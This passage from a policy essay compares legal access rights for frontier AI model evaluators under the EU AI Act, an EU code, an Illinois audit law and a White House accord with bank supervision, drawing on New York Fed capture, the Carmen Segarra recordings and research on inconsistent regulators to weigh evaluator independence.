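| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Up to everything its employees can use | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
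| EU code, before release | The developer | Not specified | Adequate access, information, time and computing | No separate fine, but possibly a larger one for breaking the Act |
| EU code, after release | The developer, by published criteria | Not specified, but access is free | The public model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Same as before release |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Civil penalties, if the attorney general seeks them |
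| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | No listed minimum | No legal penalty |

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team with the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have desks on site and daily contact with staff, but as Gyges objected, a bank cannot opt out of being examined. Congress gave American bank examiners the power to go through all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

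Large banks also pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory charges. These compromise independence less than fees do in an ordinary audit, because a bank cannot negotiate the charges or withhold them from an examiner who displeases it.

METR can publish its conclusions, which gives it one advantage over American bank examiners. The examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found.

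Some banks have switched supervisors. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Both supervisors had full legal access. Congress abolished the thrift office after the financial crisis, partly because the office had competed for institutions to supervise.

Examiners can also defer to a bank that has no power to remove them. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and concluded that the New York Fed had been too deferential to the banks. He also found that employees were afraid to speak up and waited to learn what their superiors thought. One told him that within three weeks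 on the job they had seen the "capture" of supervisors by their bank set in.

The people recalling this were looking for the causes of a disaster, so they may have exaggerated the deference. But they were also criticising their own employer, which had commissioned the report. Their fear of contradicting a superior had little to do with access, and an evaluator's staff could feel it just as easily.

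Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. She sued, claiming that she had lost her job for refusing. The New York Fed denied that her findings were the reason. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 without deciding why she was fired, because the statute she relied on required a violation of a law or regulation, and the Fed guidance she said Goldman had broken was neither.

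In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on about 46 hours of meetings that Segarra had secretly recorded. After one meeting about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, an examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The examiner suggested assuring the bank that they were asking out of curiosity and did not mean to criticise it. Goldman could not have denied these examiners access, but they still wanted it to volunteer information, and at least one was willing to be gentler to get it.

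The recordings are better evidence than the lawsuit, because they do not depend on who was right about Segarra's dismissal. But they cover only one team at one bank, and the public heard only what Segarra chose to record and the journalists chose to broadcast.

A larger study suggests that supervisors can differ widely even when they all have full access. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule decided who examined each bank next, the difference is unlikely to come from the banks. The paper found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Concern for the local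 economy and a lack of resources explained the gap better, so even when access is guaranteed, some leniency may have nothing to do with the relationship between examiner and bank.

### The choice of auditor and the quality of help

Under a right like the Commission's, a developer cannot shut out an official evaluator. The developer does not hire the experts, and they do not need its permission to return, so a harsh report does little to raise their risk of losing access. Experts who also work with developers privately are an exception. If an evaluator tests one model for the Commission this year and hopes OpenAI will invite it to test another next year, a harsh report could still put that invitation at risk.

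In Illinois, the developer still chooses its auditor and also pays the auditor a fee. Legislators could remove both kinds of leverage by having a state agency assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for this design, but random assignment works best when there are many competent auditors, and AI may have too few for it to make much difference.

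Governments could also assess models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a developer's proposal for regulation, suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Government assessors would have no client to please, but they would answer to politicians, who may want good news about a successful national company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly began to bring in Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI, but then chose someone else. The reason is not public, but an institute whose leadership can change so suddenly is not fully independent.

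Laws can do little to make a developer's staff helpful. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and its rules forbid technical constraints that seriously hinder an evaluation, but it would struggle to punish an engineer for taking three days to answer a question. If an evaluator has 20 business days and loses five to slow replies and a missing setup guide, it loses a quarter of its time even though the developer has refused nothing. The developer's staff could also answer every precise question truthfully but volunteer nothing, as Meta's researchers reportedly tended to do.

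Access beyond the legal minimum is still a favour from the developer, as is access beyond a contract. An evaluator that wanted to see early checkpoints or talk to the developer's researchers would have a reason to be lenient, as Goldman's examiners did, even though the developer could not take away the access required by law.
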